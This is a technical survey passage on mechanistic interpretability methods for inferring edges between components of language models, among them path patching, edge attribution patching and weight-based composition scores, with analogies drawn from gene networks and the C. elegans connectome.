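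Genetic compensation can instead hide a real edge. When a cell permanently loses a gene, it may increase the expression of related genes with similar functions. If a activates c, but a related gene takes over after a is knocked out, the expression of c may hardly change. The backup name mover heads in GPT-2 small compensate in a similar way when researchers disable the ordinary name mover heads.

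In 2015, Rossi and colleagues reported that temporarily reducing the product of the gene egfl7 in zebrafish caused severe blood vessel defects, but most fish with a disabling mutation in the gene had no obvious defects. The mutants had increased their expression of related genes, while the fish with the temporary reduction had not. A temporary reduction can therefore reveal an effect that a permanent knockout hides, even though the knockout removes more of the gene's function.

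## Testing edges by intervening inside a model

A gene knockout removes a gene's influence on all its targets at once. In a language model, a researcher can change what one component sends to a single receiver while every other component gets the original signal. This separates direct from indirect effects without the matrix inversion that biologists need.

### Path patching

Wang and colleagues designed path patching for this purpose. To test the edge from an S-inhibition head to a name mover's query, for example, a researcher would:

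1. Run the model on an IOI prompt and on a version with three unrelated names, and save every head's output on both.
2. Run the IOI prompt again with the S-inhibition head's output from the altered prompt. Hold all other heads at their original outputs, so that the change can reach the name mover only through the residual stream and the MLPs. Save the query that the name mover now computes.
3. Run the IOI prompt once more, insert only that query, and let everything after it recompute. Measure how far the gap between the two names' logits falls.

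The fall in step 3 shows how much the edge matters for the task. The researcher can see the direct effect on the name mover by looking at its query or its attention. When Wang and colleagues patched all four S-inhibition heads at once, the name movers attended more to the repeated name and less to the correct name.

They used the method to trace the circuit backwards. Patching each head's direct path to the logits revealed three name movers, plus two heads that pushed the output away from the right answer. Patching the paths to the name movers' queries then revealed the S-inhibition heads. Patching the paths to the S-inhibition heads' values revealed two duplicate-token heads and two induction heads, which detect the repetition in different ways. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) presents the technique as a general formalism for claims about where a behaviour is located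 in a model.

Ablating a whole component measures its total effect instead. Ablating a duplicate-token head would change a name mover's query, because the S-inhibition heads would have less information to pass on. Path patching would show no direct effect on that query, because the two heads act at different token positions and only another attention head can carry the signal between them.

### From ACDC to EAP-IG

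ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, automates the search. It starts with the complete graph and works back from the output. At each edge, it replaces the sender's signal with the value from a corrupted prompt. If the model's output changes by less than a set threshold, ACDC deletes the edge permanently. Otherwise, it restores the edge. Each test runs on a graph that earlier tests have pruned, so the result can depend on the order of the tests.

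*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) identifies ACDC's main weakness as its need for extra model runs for each edge. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, according to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), and the larger models in that paper have about a million.

Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy introduced in 2023, estimates all these effects together. For an edge from u to v, the score is

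EAP(u→v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥM

where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the sender's outputs on the normal and corrupted prompts. The gradient ∇ᵥM gives the rate at which the metric M changes with the receiver's input. Because components add their outputs to the residual stream, patching the edge changes that input by z′ᵤ − zᵤ, before any normalisation. According to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), the whole ranking takes two forward passes and one backward pass. One difference per sender and one gradient per receiver are then enough to score every edge.

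The estimate assumes that M keeps changing at the same rate throughout the patch. Suppose patching an edge lowers a receiver's input from 3 to 0, and M equals this input up to 1 and stays at 1 above that. The patch lowers M from 1 to 0, but EAP gives the edge a score of 0 because the gradient is 0 at an input of 3.

EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov published in 2024, addresses this saturation by averaging gradients between the corrupted and normal prompts:

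EAP-IG(u→v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥM( x′ + (k/m)(x − x′) ), for k = 1 to m

Here x and x′ are the two prompts as vectors. If the receiver's input rises in proportion, ten steps take the gradient at inputs of 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and so on up to 3. The gradient is 1 at the first three inputs and 0 at the rest, so the average is 0.3. Multiplying by the change of −3 gives −0.9, close to the true −1. Zhang, Hu and Wang (2025) found in *Mechanistic Unveiling of Transformer Circuits* that EAP-IG's circuits reproduced a fine-tuned GPT-2's behaviour better than EAP's did under the same settings. However, EAP-IG is m times slower, as *MINAR* (2026) notes.

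### How wrong the gradients can be

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared gradient estimates for whole components with the effects of actually patching them. If δ is the change in a component's output, the error of the estimate is

error = ½ δᵀHδ + smaller terms

where H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the gradient itself changes. Most of this curvature comes from later parts of the network. The full curvature was 2 to 66 times the component's own, and the two were almost uncorrelated, so a correction based only on the component itself doesn't work.

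Computing the main error term takes one more backward pass. On the IOI task in GPT-2, adding this term in five small steps cut the average error for the five most important heads from 18% to 3% of the range of true effects. In Pythia-410M, where the change was too large for a single step, a one-step correction raised the error from 22% to 47%, while a five-step correction lowered it from 22% to 18%.

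Such errors can leave a component out of a circuit. A head in layer 4 of GPT-2 ranked seventh by its true effect on IOI but 27th by the gradient estimate, and the correction moved it up to 12th. Zhang and Wang therefore use the ratio of the error term to the estimate as a warning sign. In Pythia-410M, a cut-off of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. It flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had errors that large.

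These tests concern components, but EAP relies on the same approximation, so its edge scores should have a similar weakness. Conclusions drawn from gradients can still be right, however. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* repeated one comparison by ablating each of GPT-2's edges directly, and the circuits ranked in the same order as with EAP and EAP-IG.

### Methods of 2025 and 2026

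RelP, which Jafari and colleagues published in 2025 and Arora and colleagues developed concurrently, needs only one backward pass. It runs the model normally but simplifies the gradient calculation. For example, the activation function SiLU multiplies its input x by a factor σ(x) between 0 and 1. RelP treats that factor as a constant, which replaces the slope at x with the slope of the line from the origin to the curve at x. It also treats attention weights and the scale of each normalisation as constants, and it halves the gradient where two signals multiply each other.

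The weight of an edge from neuron s to neuron t is then the activation of s times the simplified gradient of t with respect to s. This weight estimates the total effect of s on t if the gradient can pass through the MLPs between them, or the direct effect if the researcher blocks those routes.

Arora and colleagues compared both versions with integrated gradients on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using roughly the 1,000 most important neurons. Direct effects gave the best circuits, which retained over 80% of the model's performance with about 100,000 edges. They also report that RelP is the best attribution method on a standard benchmark.

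RelP's gradient treats attention weights as constants, so it omits any influence one head has on where another attends. The S-inhibition heads influence the name movers in this way, so a low RelP score does not rule out an edge of this kind.

Attribution graphs, which *Circuit Tracing* introduced in 2025, are the other leading approach. Arora and colleagues used neurons and RelP to reproduce a well-known example, in which a model must name the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 by hand, grouping them by concepts such as Texas, capitals and Austin. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name other states' capitals. Changing any group's activity changed the model's top answer, except for the group representing the concept of a state. This is evidence that the groups matter, but it doesn't test the edges between them, because each intervention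 changes all of a group's outputs.

Newer methods mostly refine these ideas. Barez and colleagues describe PEAP, which scores edges between token positions and so keeps information that averaging would lose. Other methods use optimisation to learn which edges to keep. *Beyond Patching* (November 2026) proposes analysing the gradients' spectrum. It points out that EAP and EAP-IG both need a corrupted prompt that matches the original, which is hard to write for many behaviours. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* describes the common practice of ranking edges with gradients and then confirming the top ones by intervening.

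### Guo, Li and Chen on observation and intervention

Researchers often choose SAE features by observation and then use them for interventions. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, examined when observation can predict the result. Let H be a layer's activations, F(H) the log-probability of the right answer, and Δ(H) the edit that an intervention makes. They define the intervention's attribution as

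α = E[ Δ(H) · ∇F(H) ]

This is the average effect on the answer if F keeps changing at its current rate.

They prove that observational data do not in general determine α. Suppose a layer has two activations, and two prompts produce the values (1, 0) and (2, 0). The model's outputs are 1 and 2. The output could equal the first activation, or the first activation plus five times the second. Both formulas fit the data perfectly, but if a researcher raises the second activation by 1, the first formula predicts no change and the second predicts a rise of 5. Any other number in place of the 5 would fit just as well, so the data don't even determine the sign of the effect.

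The same argument holds for any number of prompts if the average edit moves the activations in a direction in which they don't naturally vary. Other observational statistics don't help, because correlations, rank tests and probe coefficients are all the same under either formula. In the experiments, at least 99.9% of the typical steering edit lay outside the observed variation. This figure is high partly because Guo and colleagues compared prompts only within small groups that shared a task, an answer and a length. The largest group had 11 prompts, so its activations could vary in at most ten independent directions.

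The second result explains why a linear probe, which predicts the answer's log-probability from a feature's activity, can be wrong about an intervention. If ρ is the change that the probe implies, then

ρ − α = s + c − e

- s, the Stein residual, compares the slope across prompts with the model's average local slope. If the output rises from 0 to 1 between two groups of prompts but is flat near both, the probe finds a positive slope although small edits do nothing.
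- c, the omitted-variable term, arises when the probe's feature varies together with something the edit leaves alone. Suppose two activations are always equal and the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first predicts that raising it by 1 raises the output by 1, but the true effect is 0.
- e, the edit-gradient covariance, is nonzero if the edit tends to be larger, or smaller, on the prompts where the output responds most strongly to it. Suppose a feature has an activation of 2 on half the prompts, where the output's slope is 1, and an activation of 0 on the rest, where the slope is 0. Ablating it lowers the output by 1 on average, but multiplying the average edit by the average slope gives a fall of only 0.5. Steering adds the same amount every time, so e is 0.

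Guo and colleagues then tested GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, each with an SAE at one layer. They used 7,063 prompts to select features and 1,755 others for evaluation. The eleven tasks included facts about countries, arithmetic and IOI.

For small steering edits, the gradient predicted the effect almost exactly and was more accurate than the probe for all 380 combinations of feature and task. These features were chosen for their large probe coefficients, which were typically 130 to 400 times the actual effect. But for features chosen by another observational method, the gradient's prediction was off by more than half in most cases when the edit was five times the feature's maximum activation.

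They also ablated single features and checked whether each method predicted the direction of the change.

| Model | Gradient: right sign | Probe: right sign |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% |

The probe's strange figures partly reflect how it was tested. A prediction of zero counted as wrong, and the probe read only the final token, where many features are inactive. Probes on activity averaged over the prompt almost never predicted zero effect, but their predictions had the opposite sign to the gradient's in 16% to 54% of cases and still tended to be too large.

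The difference also affects which features a researcher would choose. In 28 combinations of model and task, Guo and colleagues took the features that an observational method had selected and looked for the one with the largest response to small steering edits. The gradient ranked that feature first in all 28 cases, the observational method in four and the probe coefficient in two. Choosing at random would find it in about three. In every model and task tested, ablating sets of features chosen by gradient had a larger effect on new prompts than ablating sets chosen by correlation.

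### What carries over to edges between features

Guo and colleagues measured effects on the model's answer. To apply the theory to an edge from feature A to a later feature B, we can instead let F be B's value just before ReLU. The proof needs a smooth function, and this value is smooth, while B's activation after ReLU has a corner at zero. Co-activation statistics therefore do not in general determine how B would respond to a change in A.

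The omitted-variable example then corresponds to common input. If the text always raises two activations together, and A reads one while B reads the other, then A and B correlate perfectly even though changing A has no effect on B.

The percentages do not carry over to edges between features. Gradients might predict B better than they predict the answer, because fewer nonlinear steps lie in between, or they might predict it less well, because B can switch on or off abruptly. Only a test on pairs of features could show which. The ablations by Balcells and colleagues are more direct evidence about edges, and in them Pearson's correlation was only weakly related to effect size.

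The result also concerns total effects, because every component after the edit can respond. To measure a direct effect, the researcher would have to hold the components between A and B constant. The proof also assumes that the researcher has only observational data. A model's weights rule out most of the other functions that would fit such data, so a method that uses both weights and activity could still identify an edge.

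### Replacement values, metrics and unnatural states

An intervention's result depends on what replaces the original signal. For IOI, Wang and colleagues replaced outputs with their averages over prompts with three different names. If they had averaged over IOI prompts, in which a name always repeats, the average output of a duplicate-token head would still have indicated a repetition. Replacing the head's output with that average would have made the head look less important than it is.

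*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) found that ablating and steering the same SAE feature can lead to opposite conclusions about whether it affects the output. In a toy model, some concepts had a matching SAE feature that was never active when the concept was present. Setting the feature to zero therefore changed nothing, but adding its direction to the activations strongly affected the right output. Two of 22 matched features in a well-trained SAE were inactive in this way, as was one of seven in GPT-2 small. An edge test that only ablates such a feature would find no outgoing edges.

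The metric can also hide an edge. If an edge raises the logits of "Sam" and "Elon" equally, removing it doesn't change the gap between them. The circuit found depends on the prompts as well. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, a circuit found on IOI prompts scored only 0.14 for faithfulness on a sequence-completion task, and the sequence-completion circuit scored −0.15 on IOI. A circuit found on an equal mix of both scored 0.84 on IOI and 0.46 on sequence completion.

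Patching can also create a state that no real prompt would produce, because it combines one component's activity on one prompt with the rest of the model's activity on another. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which patching part of an activation changed the output through a normally dormant pathway. An edge in such a pathway exists in the weights, but the model doesn't use it on the original prompt.

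Even a large effect may not involve the information the researcher has in mind. Quirke copied a head's activity in Qwen2.5-7B from a prompt about adding times to one about subtracting them. The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.21, which suggested that the head carried an instruction to add. But the rise was 1.34 in a control where both prompts required the same operation, so the head was probably carrying general context from the first prompt.

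### Redundancy and self-repair

Suppose a component c takes the larger of two inputs, b₁ and b₂:

c = max(b₁, b₂)

Both inputs are 1 on the normal prompt, and ablation sets them to 0.

| Ablated | b₁ | b₂ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| b₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Testing one edge at a time would suggest that neither edge exists. ACDC would delete whichever edge it tested first and keep the other, because removing the second would then lower c to 0. Gradient methods can also miss an edge. If b₂ is 0.8 instead of 1, small changes in b₂ have no effect on c, so EAP gives its edge a score of 0. EAP-IG also gives that edge 0 if the inputs rise in proportion, because b₂ is then smaller than b₁ at every step.

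Running the experiment in reverse reveals both edges, because restoring either input when both are at 0 raises c. But if c instead outputs the smaller of its inputs, restoring one while the other stays at 0 does nothing, whereas ablating either lowers c to 0. A researcher who doesn't know how c combines its inputs needs to run both experiments.

In this example, b₂ stays the same when b₁ disappears, but in self-repair the remaining components change what they do, as the eight backup name movers did. Before the ordinary name movers were disabled, four of the backup heads behaved much like them, two copied both names equally, and two tended to copy the repeated name or the subject of a clause. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to compensate because its training used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network.

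Path patching avoids self-repair in some cases. When Wang and colleagues patched only a name mover's direct path to the logits, the backup heads received their usual input and could not compensate, so the name movers' effects were clearly visible. But when the receiver is in an earlier layer, everything after it is recomputed, and later heads can offset part of the edge's effect on the answer.

Wang and colleagues also tested their circuit for missing components. They removed a set of heads K from both the circuit and the full model, then compared the two logit gaps. If the circuit is complete, the gaps should be similar for every K. The gaps were similar for random sets and for whole groups such as the name movers. But when Wang and colleagues searched for the sets with the largest difference by adding heads one at a time, the difference reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's normal logit gap.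 Most of these sets mixed heads from several groups, so testing one group at a time would not have found them.

Quirke measured combinations more thoroughly by ablating all 31 non-empty subsets of the five most important heads for a task. In Qwen2.5-7B, one head in layer 23 accounted for most of the effect on arithmetic. In Llama 3 8B, answering questions about the properties of digits depended on a group of five heads. The effect of a single head can therefore be more informative for some tasks than for others.

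Testing every combination of edges is impractical. GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges form about 528 million pairs, before counting larger groups. Zhang and Wang's correction doesn't avoid this problem, because it treats each component separately, and accounting for interactions between them would require a calculation for every pair. Researchers can instead ablate a group of components they suspect do the same job, as Wang and colleagues did with the name movers.

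## Combining known weights with activity

A model's weights specify how its components are connected, so a researcher who starts from them needs co-activation only to infer which connections carry a signal. Biologists rarely have a comparable wiring map of a nervous system, though they have one for the worm *C. elegans*.

### Composition strength

Elhage and colleagues use weight matrices to measure how strongly an attention head A could influence a later head B. Let OV(A) be the product of A's output and value matrices, which determines what A writes. Let QK(B) be the product of B's query and key matrices, which determines where B attends. A can then influence B in three ways:

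Q-composition = ‖QK(B)ᵀ · OV(A)‖ / ( ‖QK(B)‖ · ‖OV(A)‖ )

K-composition = ‖QK(B) · OV(A)‖ / ( ‖QK(B)‖ · ‖OV(A)‖ )

V-composition = ‖OV(B) · OV(A)‖ / ( ‖OV(B)‖ · ‖OV(A)‖ )

The bars denote the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Q- and K-composition change where B attends, and V-composition changes what B copies from there. The S-inhibition heads, for example, influence the name movers through Q-composition.

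*formalizing composition* notes that the norm of a product cannot exceed the product of the norms, so each ratio lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions and A wrote only to the first. V-composition would be 1 if B copied only the first dimension, 0 if it copied only the second, and about 0.71 if it copied both equally.

Unrelated heads seldom score exactly 0. For random matrices in a stream with d dimensions, the ratio is about 1/√d, or 0.04 in GPT-2 small. Elhage and colleagues therefore subtract the value expected for random matrices. In a two-layer model without MLPs, the only significant composition they found was K-composition between one first-layer head and some second-layer heads. The first-layer head mainly attends to the previous token. Those second-layer heads are induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what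 came after it. A software bug distorted the original diagram of these composition strengths, and the researchers later published a corrected one.

### Virtual weights and interference

The same calculation works for features. *Circuit Tracing* uses cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from the stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. The virtual weight from feature s to a later feature t is

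V(s,t) = ( Σ d(s,ℓ) ) · e(t)

where d(s,ℓ) is the vector that s writes at layer ℓ, e(t) is the vector that t uses to read the stream, and the sum covers the layers from s up to the one before t. On a given token, s contributes its activation times V(s,t) to the input of t. This covers only the path straight through the stream. Feature s can also influence t through attention heads, which carry its signal between tokens, or through other features.

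Because the weight is the same on every input, a connection seen on one prompt should often appear on others. Ge and colleagues call this edge invariance. If s was a main cause of t's activity on one prompt, t will usually be active again when s is, unless features that suppress t are also active.

But millions of features share the stream, so every pair has some virtual weight, and some of these weights are large by chance. In a stream with 1,000 dimensions, two random unit vectors typically have an inner product of about 0.03. Ten million features form about 50 trillion pairs, and chance would give thousands of them an inner product above 0.2. If two features are never active together, the weight between them has no effect, however large it is, and is called interference.

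*Circuit Tracing* examined how often large weights connect features that are never active together, using 1,000 features from an 18-layer model and their activity on about 150 million tokens. Even among positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected such features. The paper treats this result as suggestive, because a larger sample might include tokens on which some of these weights matter. Large negative weights need a different interpretation, because if one feature strongly suppresses another, that suppression may be why the two are never active together.

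### Filtering weights by co-activation

One way to reduce interference is to multiply each virtual weight by a measure of co-activation. If aₛ and aₜ are the activations of the two features, the expected residual attribution (ERA) is

ERA(s,t) = E[ 1(aₜ > 0) · aₛ ] · V(s,t)

where 1(aₜ > 0) is 1 if t is active and 0 otherwise. This is the average contribution of s to t across all tokens, counting only those on which t is active. Weak activations are often hard to interpret, so *Circuit Tracing* also introduces a target-weighted version (TWERA), which gives more weight to tokens on which t is strongly active:

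TWERA(s,t) = ( E[ aₜ · aₛ ] / E[ aₜ ] ) · V(s,t)

Suppose feature s has an activation of 2 on 100 of 1,000 tokens and is inactive on the rest. The table shows four possible targets, each with an activation of 1 whenever it is active.

| Target | Tokens active | Tokens active with s | Virtual weight | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t₁ | 50 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.040 | 0.80 |
| t₂ | 200 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
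| t₃ | 100 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.10 |
| t₄ | 400 | 16 | 1 | 0.032 | 0.08 |

The raw weights put t₂ first, although s never affects it. Both filtered scores remove t₂ and put t₁ first.

This use of co-activation avoids two errors of purely statistical methods. If two features share a source but have no weight between them, their ERA and TWERA scores are both 0, however strongly the features correlate. If s is active on every token, its PMI with any target is 0, but ERA and TWERA still include its contribution.

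In the 18-layer model, many of the largest virtual weights connected a feature for naming a game to features with no clear relation to games. Ranking by TWERA removed many of these connections and kept sensible ones, such as the one to a feature for ultimate frisbee. Restricting the analysis to a narrow domain also helps. When the researchers ran 10,000 two-number addition problems and kept only features active on at least ten of them, most of the remaining edges were interpretable.

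*Circuit Tracing* also describes several limits. Many extremely small virtual weights get high TWERA scores, so co-activation is changing the ranking as well as removing interference. In the table, t₃ outranks t₄ although its weight is 20 times smaller. TWERA also handles inhibition poorly. If s suppresses t completely, the two are never active together and the score is 0. ERA also leaves out everything attention carries between tokens.

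Interpretable edges are only indirect evidence that a filter works. A stronger test is to remove weights and measure the model's predictions, as *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* does. It treats ERA and TWERA as approximations of a weight's "effectiveness", or how much the weight changes the model's output:

effectiveness = ½ E[ Varₚ(c) ]

Here c is the list of the weight's contributions to the logits, and the variance weights each token by its predicted probability p. If a weight adds 1 to the logit of a token with probability 0.5, the weight's effectiveness on that input is 0.125. If the token's probability is 0.001, the effectiveness is only 0.0005. Other paths make "utions" very unlikely, which is why the large weight from "IN" to "utions" has so little effect.

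The great majority of the most effective weights improved the model's predictions. Moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful, so a connection can carry a signal and still make the predictions worse. The model has 2.9 million parameters but 331 million virtual weights, and nearly half of a random sample of these had a positive average effect on its predictions. Even a filter that kept only helpful weights might therefore leave tens of millions. Keeping 90% of the total benefit might take only 2.4% of all the virtual weights, but that is still about 8 million for a model with one layer.

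### Transformer Connectomics

Neuroscientists distinguish structural connectivity, the physical wiring between brain regions, from functional connectivity, the correlation between their activity. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer Connectomics*, measure both for attention heads. They borrow only the statistical methods and do not claim that transformers work like brains.

Their structural connectivity is the sum of the numerators in the three composition formulas above. They do not divide by the norms, so heads with larger weights get higher values. They compute it only from earlier heads to later ones.

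To measure functional connectivity, they record xᵢ(t), the size of the vector that head i adds to the residual stream at token t, while the model processes a varied sample of text. They then compute Pearson's correlation between these sizes for each pair of heads. All heads read from the same stream, so a token with a large residual-stream vector could increase many heads' outputs together. The main version of the measure is therefore a partial correlation that adjusts for r(t), that vector's size. For example, if two heads have a correlation of 0.6 with each other and 0.7 with r, the corrected value is (0.6 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or about 0.22.

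The correction removes only the common input that comes from the size of the stream. If two heads both respond to repeated names, and repetition is unrelated to the size of the stream, their correlation stays the same. Heads in the same layer remained strongly correlated in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. Li and colleagues attribute this to the heads' shared input.

Heads in the same layer work in parallel, so none of these correlations between them can reflect an edge, even when they are strong. In Llama 3.1 8B, heads come in groups of four that share key and value matrices. The average absolute correlation between heads in the same layer was 0.36 within groups and 0.18 between groups, so sharing weights seems to have doubled it.

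### Recovering roles in the IOI circuit

Li and colleagues next tested whether functional connectivity could recover the seven groups of heads in the IOI circuit. They ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 tokens of general text and not on IOI prompts. A clustering algorithm then sorted the heads into communities with stronger correlations among themselves than expected. They compared the communities, C, with the published roles, Y, using normalised mutual information (NMI):

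NMI = 2 I(C; Y) / ( H(C) + H(Y) )

Here, I is mutual information and H is entropy. NMI is 1 if communities and roles match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated. The paper also reports purity, the share of the 26 heads that are in the main community for their role.

| Test | NMI | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, uncorrected correlation | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| GPT-2 small, corrected for stream size | 0.37 | 0.81 |
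| Same architecture with random weights | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Shuffled role labels (average) | about 0.17 | about 0.66 |

The shuffled labels are the fairer baseline for NMI because shuffling keeps the trained model's communities, and with only 26 heads and seven roles, some agreement arises by chance. The result is still well above this baseline, and all four comparisons were statistically significant. Purity is less informative, because putting every head in a single community would give a perfect score.

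Roles also tend to vary with depth, so communities that partly followed the layers would match the roles better than chance. The random-weight model's low score suggests that architecture alone does not explain the match. Shuffling labels only among heads in neighbouring layers would test more directly whether depth explains it.

Even a perfect match would not reveal the circuit's edges. The duplicate-token, S-inhibition and name-mover heads would be in three separate communities, but the signal passes from one group to the next. Drawing edges within communities would miss every step of that path and connect the name movers to one another, although they do similar work in parallel. Li and colleagues therefore present the communities as candidates for testing by intervention.

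### How closely correlation follows the weights

Li and colleagues correlate structural and functional connectivity across all pairs of heads in different layers. A correlation of 1 would mean that functional connectivity rises in exact proportion to structural connectivity. For whole models, the correlation was 0.075 in Llama 3.1 8B, −0.03 in GPT-2 small and 0.00 in Pythia-160M.

Dividing each model into thirds by depth gave less uniform results. In Llama, the correlation fell from 0.173 in the early layers to 0.104 in the middle and 0.011 in the late ones. In Pythia-160M, it fell from 0.40 in the early layers to −0.07 in the late ones. GPT-2 small, which has the same number of layers and heads as Pythia-160M, instead reached 0.20 in both the middle and late layers. Even the highest correlation, 0.40, means structural connectivity accounts for only 16% of the variation in functional connectivity.

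Heads may communicate often even if structural and functional connectivity agree only weakly. Structural connectivity includes connections the model may not use, and the graph omits MLPs, which can carry signals from one head to another. Functional connectivity measures only the size of a head's output, so it would miss an S-inhibition head's effect on which name a name mover copied if the size of the name mover's output stayed the same.

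### Wiring and signals in a worm

*C. elegans* has 302 neurons and an almost complete wiring map, but *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* describes the relationship between the wiring and the worm's neural activity as unresolved. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested this relationship by intervention, using light to activate neurons in the head one at a time and recording how the others responded. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. Of these, 1,310 (6%) met their strict criteria for a functional connection. The measured responses are total effects, because a signal could take any route between the two neurons.

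The responses only partly matched the wiring. Neurons were most likely to have a functional connection when they were directly wired, and the likelihood fell as the shortest path between them grew longer. But many directly wired pairs showed reliable evidence of no response. When Randi and colleagues simulated the responses that the wiring should produce along all paths, the simulation predicted the measured strengths worse than assuming the average response for every pair. Adjusting the strengths and signs of the wired connections to fit the data improved the agreement, but it remained poor.

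This is partly because neurons can also communicate by releasing molecules that spread through the surrounding fluid. In mutant worms with defects in this kind of signalling, responses matched the wiring somewhat better. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that had a functional connection in normal worms but not in the mutants. A transformer has no such hidden channel, because every signal passes through its weights and its residual stream.

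Randi and colleagues also tried to predict the correlations between neurons in undisturbed worms. The number of synapses between two neurons was a poor predictor, and the wiring simulation was better but still fairly poor. A simulation built from the measured responses did best, especially when it drove activity through a chosen set of six neurons. The correlations therefore reflected the spread of signals more closely than the direct wiring.

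*Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network* (Dvali, Seguin and colleagues, 2024) compares the overall organisation of the two networks. According to *How a neural network's signaling relates to its structure*, a conference talk on this work, the neurons of the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, form a distinct community in both. Many other common measures of network structure differ greatly between the two networks.

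## Measuring whether inferred edges are correct

Neuroscientists could check the worm's wiring map against measured responses. A researcher who infers edges in a language model also needs something to check them against and a score for the comparison. The researcher has to choose that score carefully because true edges are rare.

### Edge scores when true edges are rare

GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of attention heads in different layers. Suppose 95 of them, or 1%, are true edges, and a method finds 80% of these but wrongly accepts 10% of the other pairs.

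| | True edges | Other pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 76 | 941 | 1,017 |
| Rejected | 19 | 8,468 | 8,487 |
| Total | 95 | 9,409 | 9,504 |

The precision is 76/1,017, or 7.5%, so about 12 of every 13 accepted edges are false.

The ROC AUC does not show this. The ROC curve plots the share of true edges accepted against the share of other pairs accepted as the researcher lowers the cut-off. A curve made of straight lines through this method's result has an area of 0.85, which sounds good. If true edges were a hundred times rarer, the area would be the same, because each axis measures a share of its own group, but precision would fall. With 100 million pairs of SAE features and 10,000 true edges, the same two rates would give 8,000 true edges and about 10 million false ones. Even for the head pairs, a method would have to wrongly accept no more than 0.8% of the other pairs to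 reach 50% precision at the same recall.

Precision is hard to compare across networks because it depends on how common true edges are. A random ranking has an area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) roughly equal to the share of candidate pairs that are true edges. An AUPR of 0.1 is therefore ten times the chance level if 1% of pairs are true edges, but no better than chance if 10% are.

The method above has a structural Hamming distance of 19 + 941 = 960, about ten times worse than an empty graph, which scores 95. A graph with 80 true edges and 80 false ones would also score 95, although it would be far more useful to a researcher who plans to test each edge by intervention. The small circuits used to evaluate CircuitLasso had the same problem.

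Two scores can move in opposite directions on the same data. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, inferred gene networks from the attention weights of scGPT, a transformer trained on gene expression. As the number of cells rose from 200 to 3,000, the ROC AUC, which measures the quality of the whole ranking, rose from 0.86 to 0.93. But the F1 score of the top-ranked edges, the ones a biologist would use, fell in all nine runs between 200 and 1,000 cells, and in seven of the nine after that.

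### Faithfulness of the whole circuit

When nobody knows the true edges, researchers usually test whether the circuit as a whole behaves like the model. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define the faithfulness of a circuit C in a model N as

f = [ m(C) − m(∅) ] / [ m(N) − m(∅) ]

where m is the gap between the logits of two answers and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. A circuit with f = 1 has the same logit gap as the full model. To avoid choosing a single size, they measure f for circuits that contain from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and calculate two areas:

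- The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f against circuit size. Higher is better. It can exceed 1, because a circuit without the edges that favour the wrong answer may have a larger logit gap than the full model.
- The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1. Lower is better.

For IOI in GPT-2 small, random circuits had a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75. A method would get exactly these scores if its circuits had no effect at any size up to half of the edges, since the calculation then uses a straight line from 0 at half of the edges to 1 at the full model. The scores also give little weight to small circuits, which are the ones a person could hope to understand. Circuits with up to 1% of the edges, about 325 in GPT-2 small, cover only 1% of the horizontal axis.

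*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) raises another objection to CMD. A method may correctly identify components that work against the right answer, but including them lowers f and so worsens the CMD.

The result also depends on how the test treats components outside the circuit. *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes an IOI circuit in Llama-3.2-1B, found with EAP-IG, that contains 371 of 528 nodes. It scored a perfect 1.00 in a patching test but 0.35 when it ran alone. A circuit of individual neurons found with the same method scored 1.00 and 0.24. One found with EAP scored 0.89 and −0.35. The negative score means that this circuit preferred the wrong name when it ran alone.

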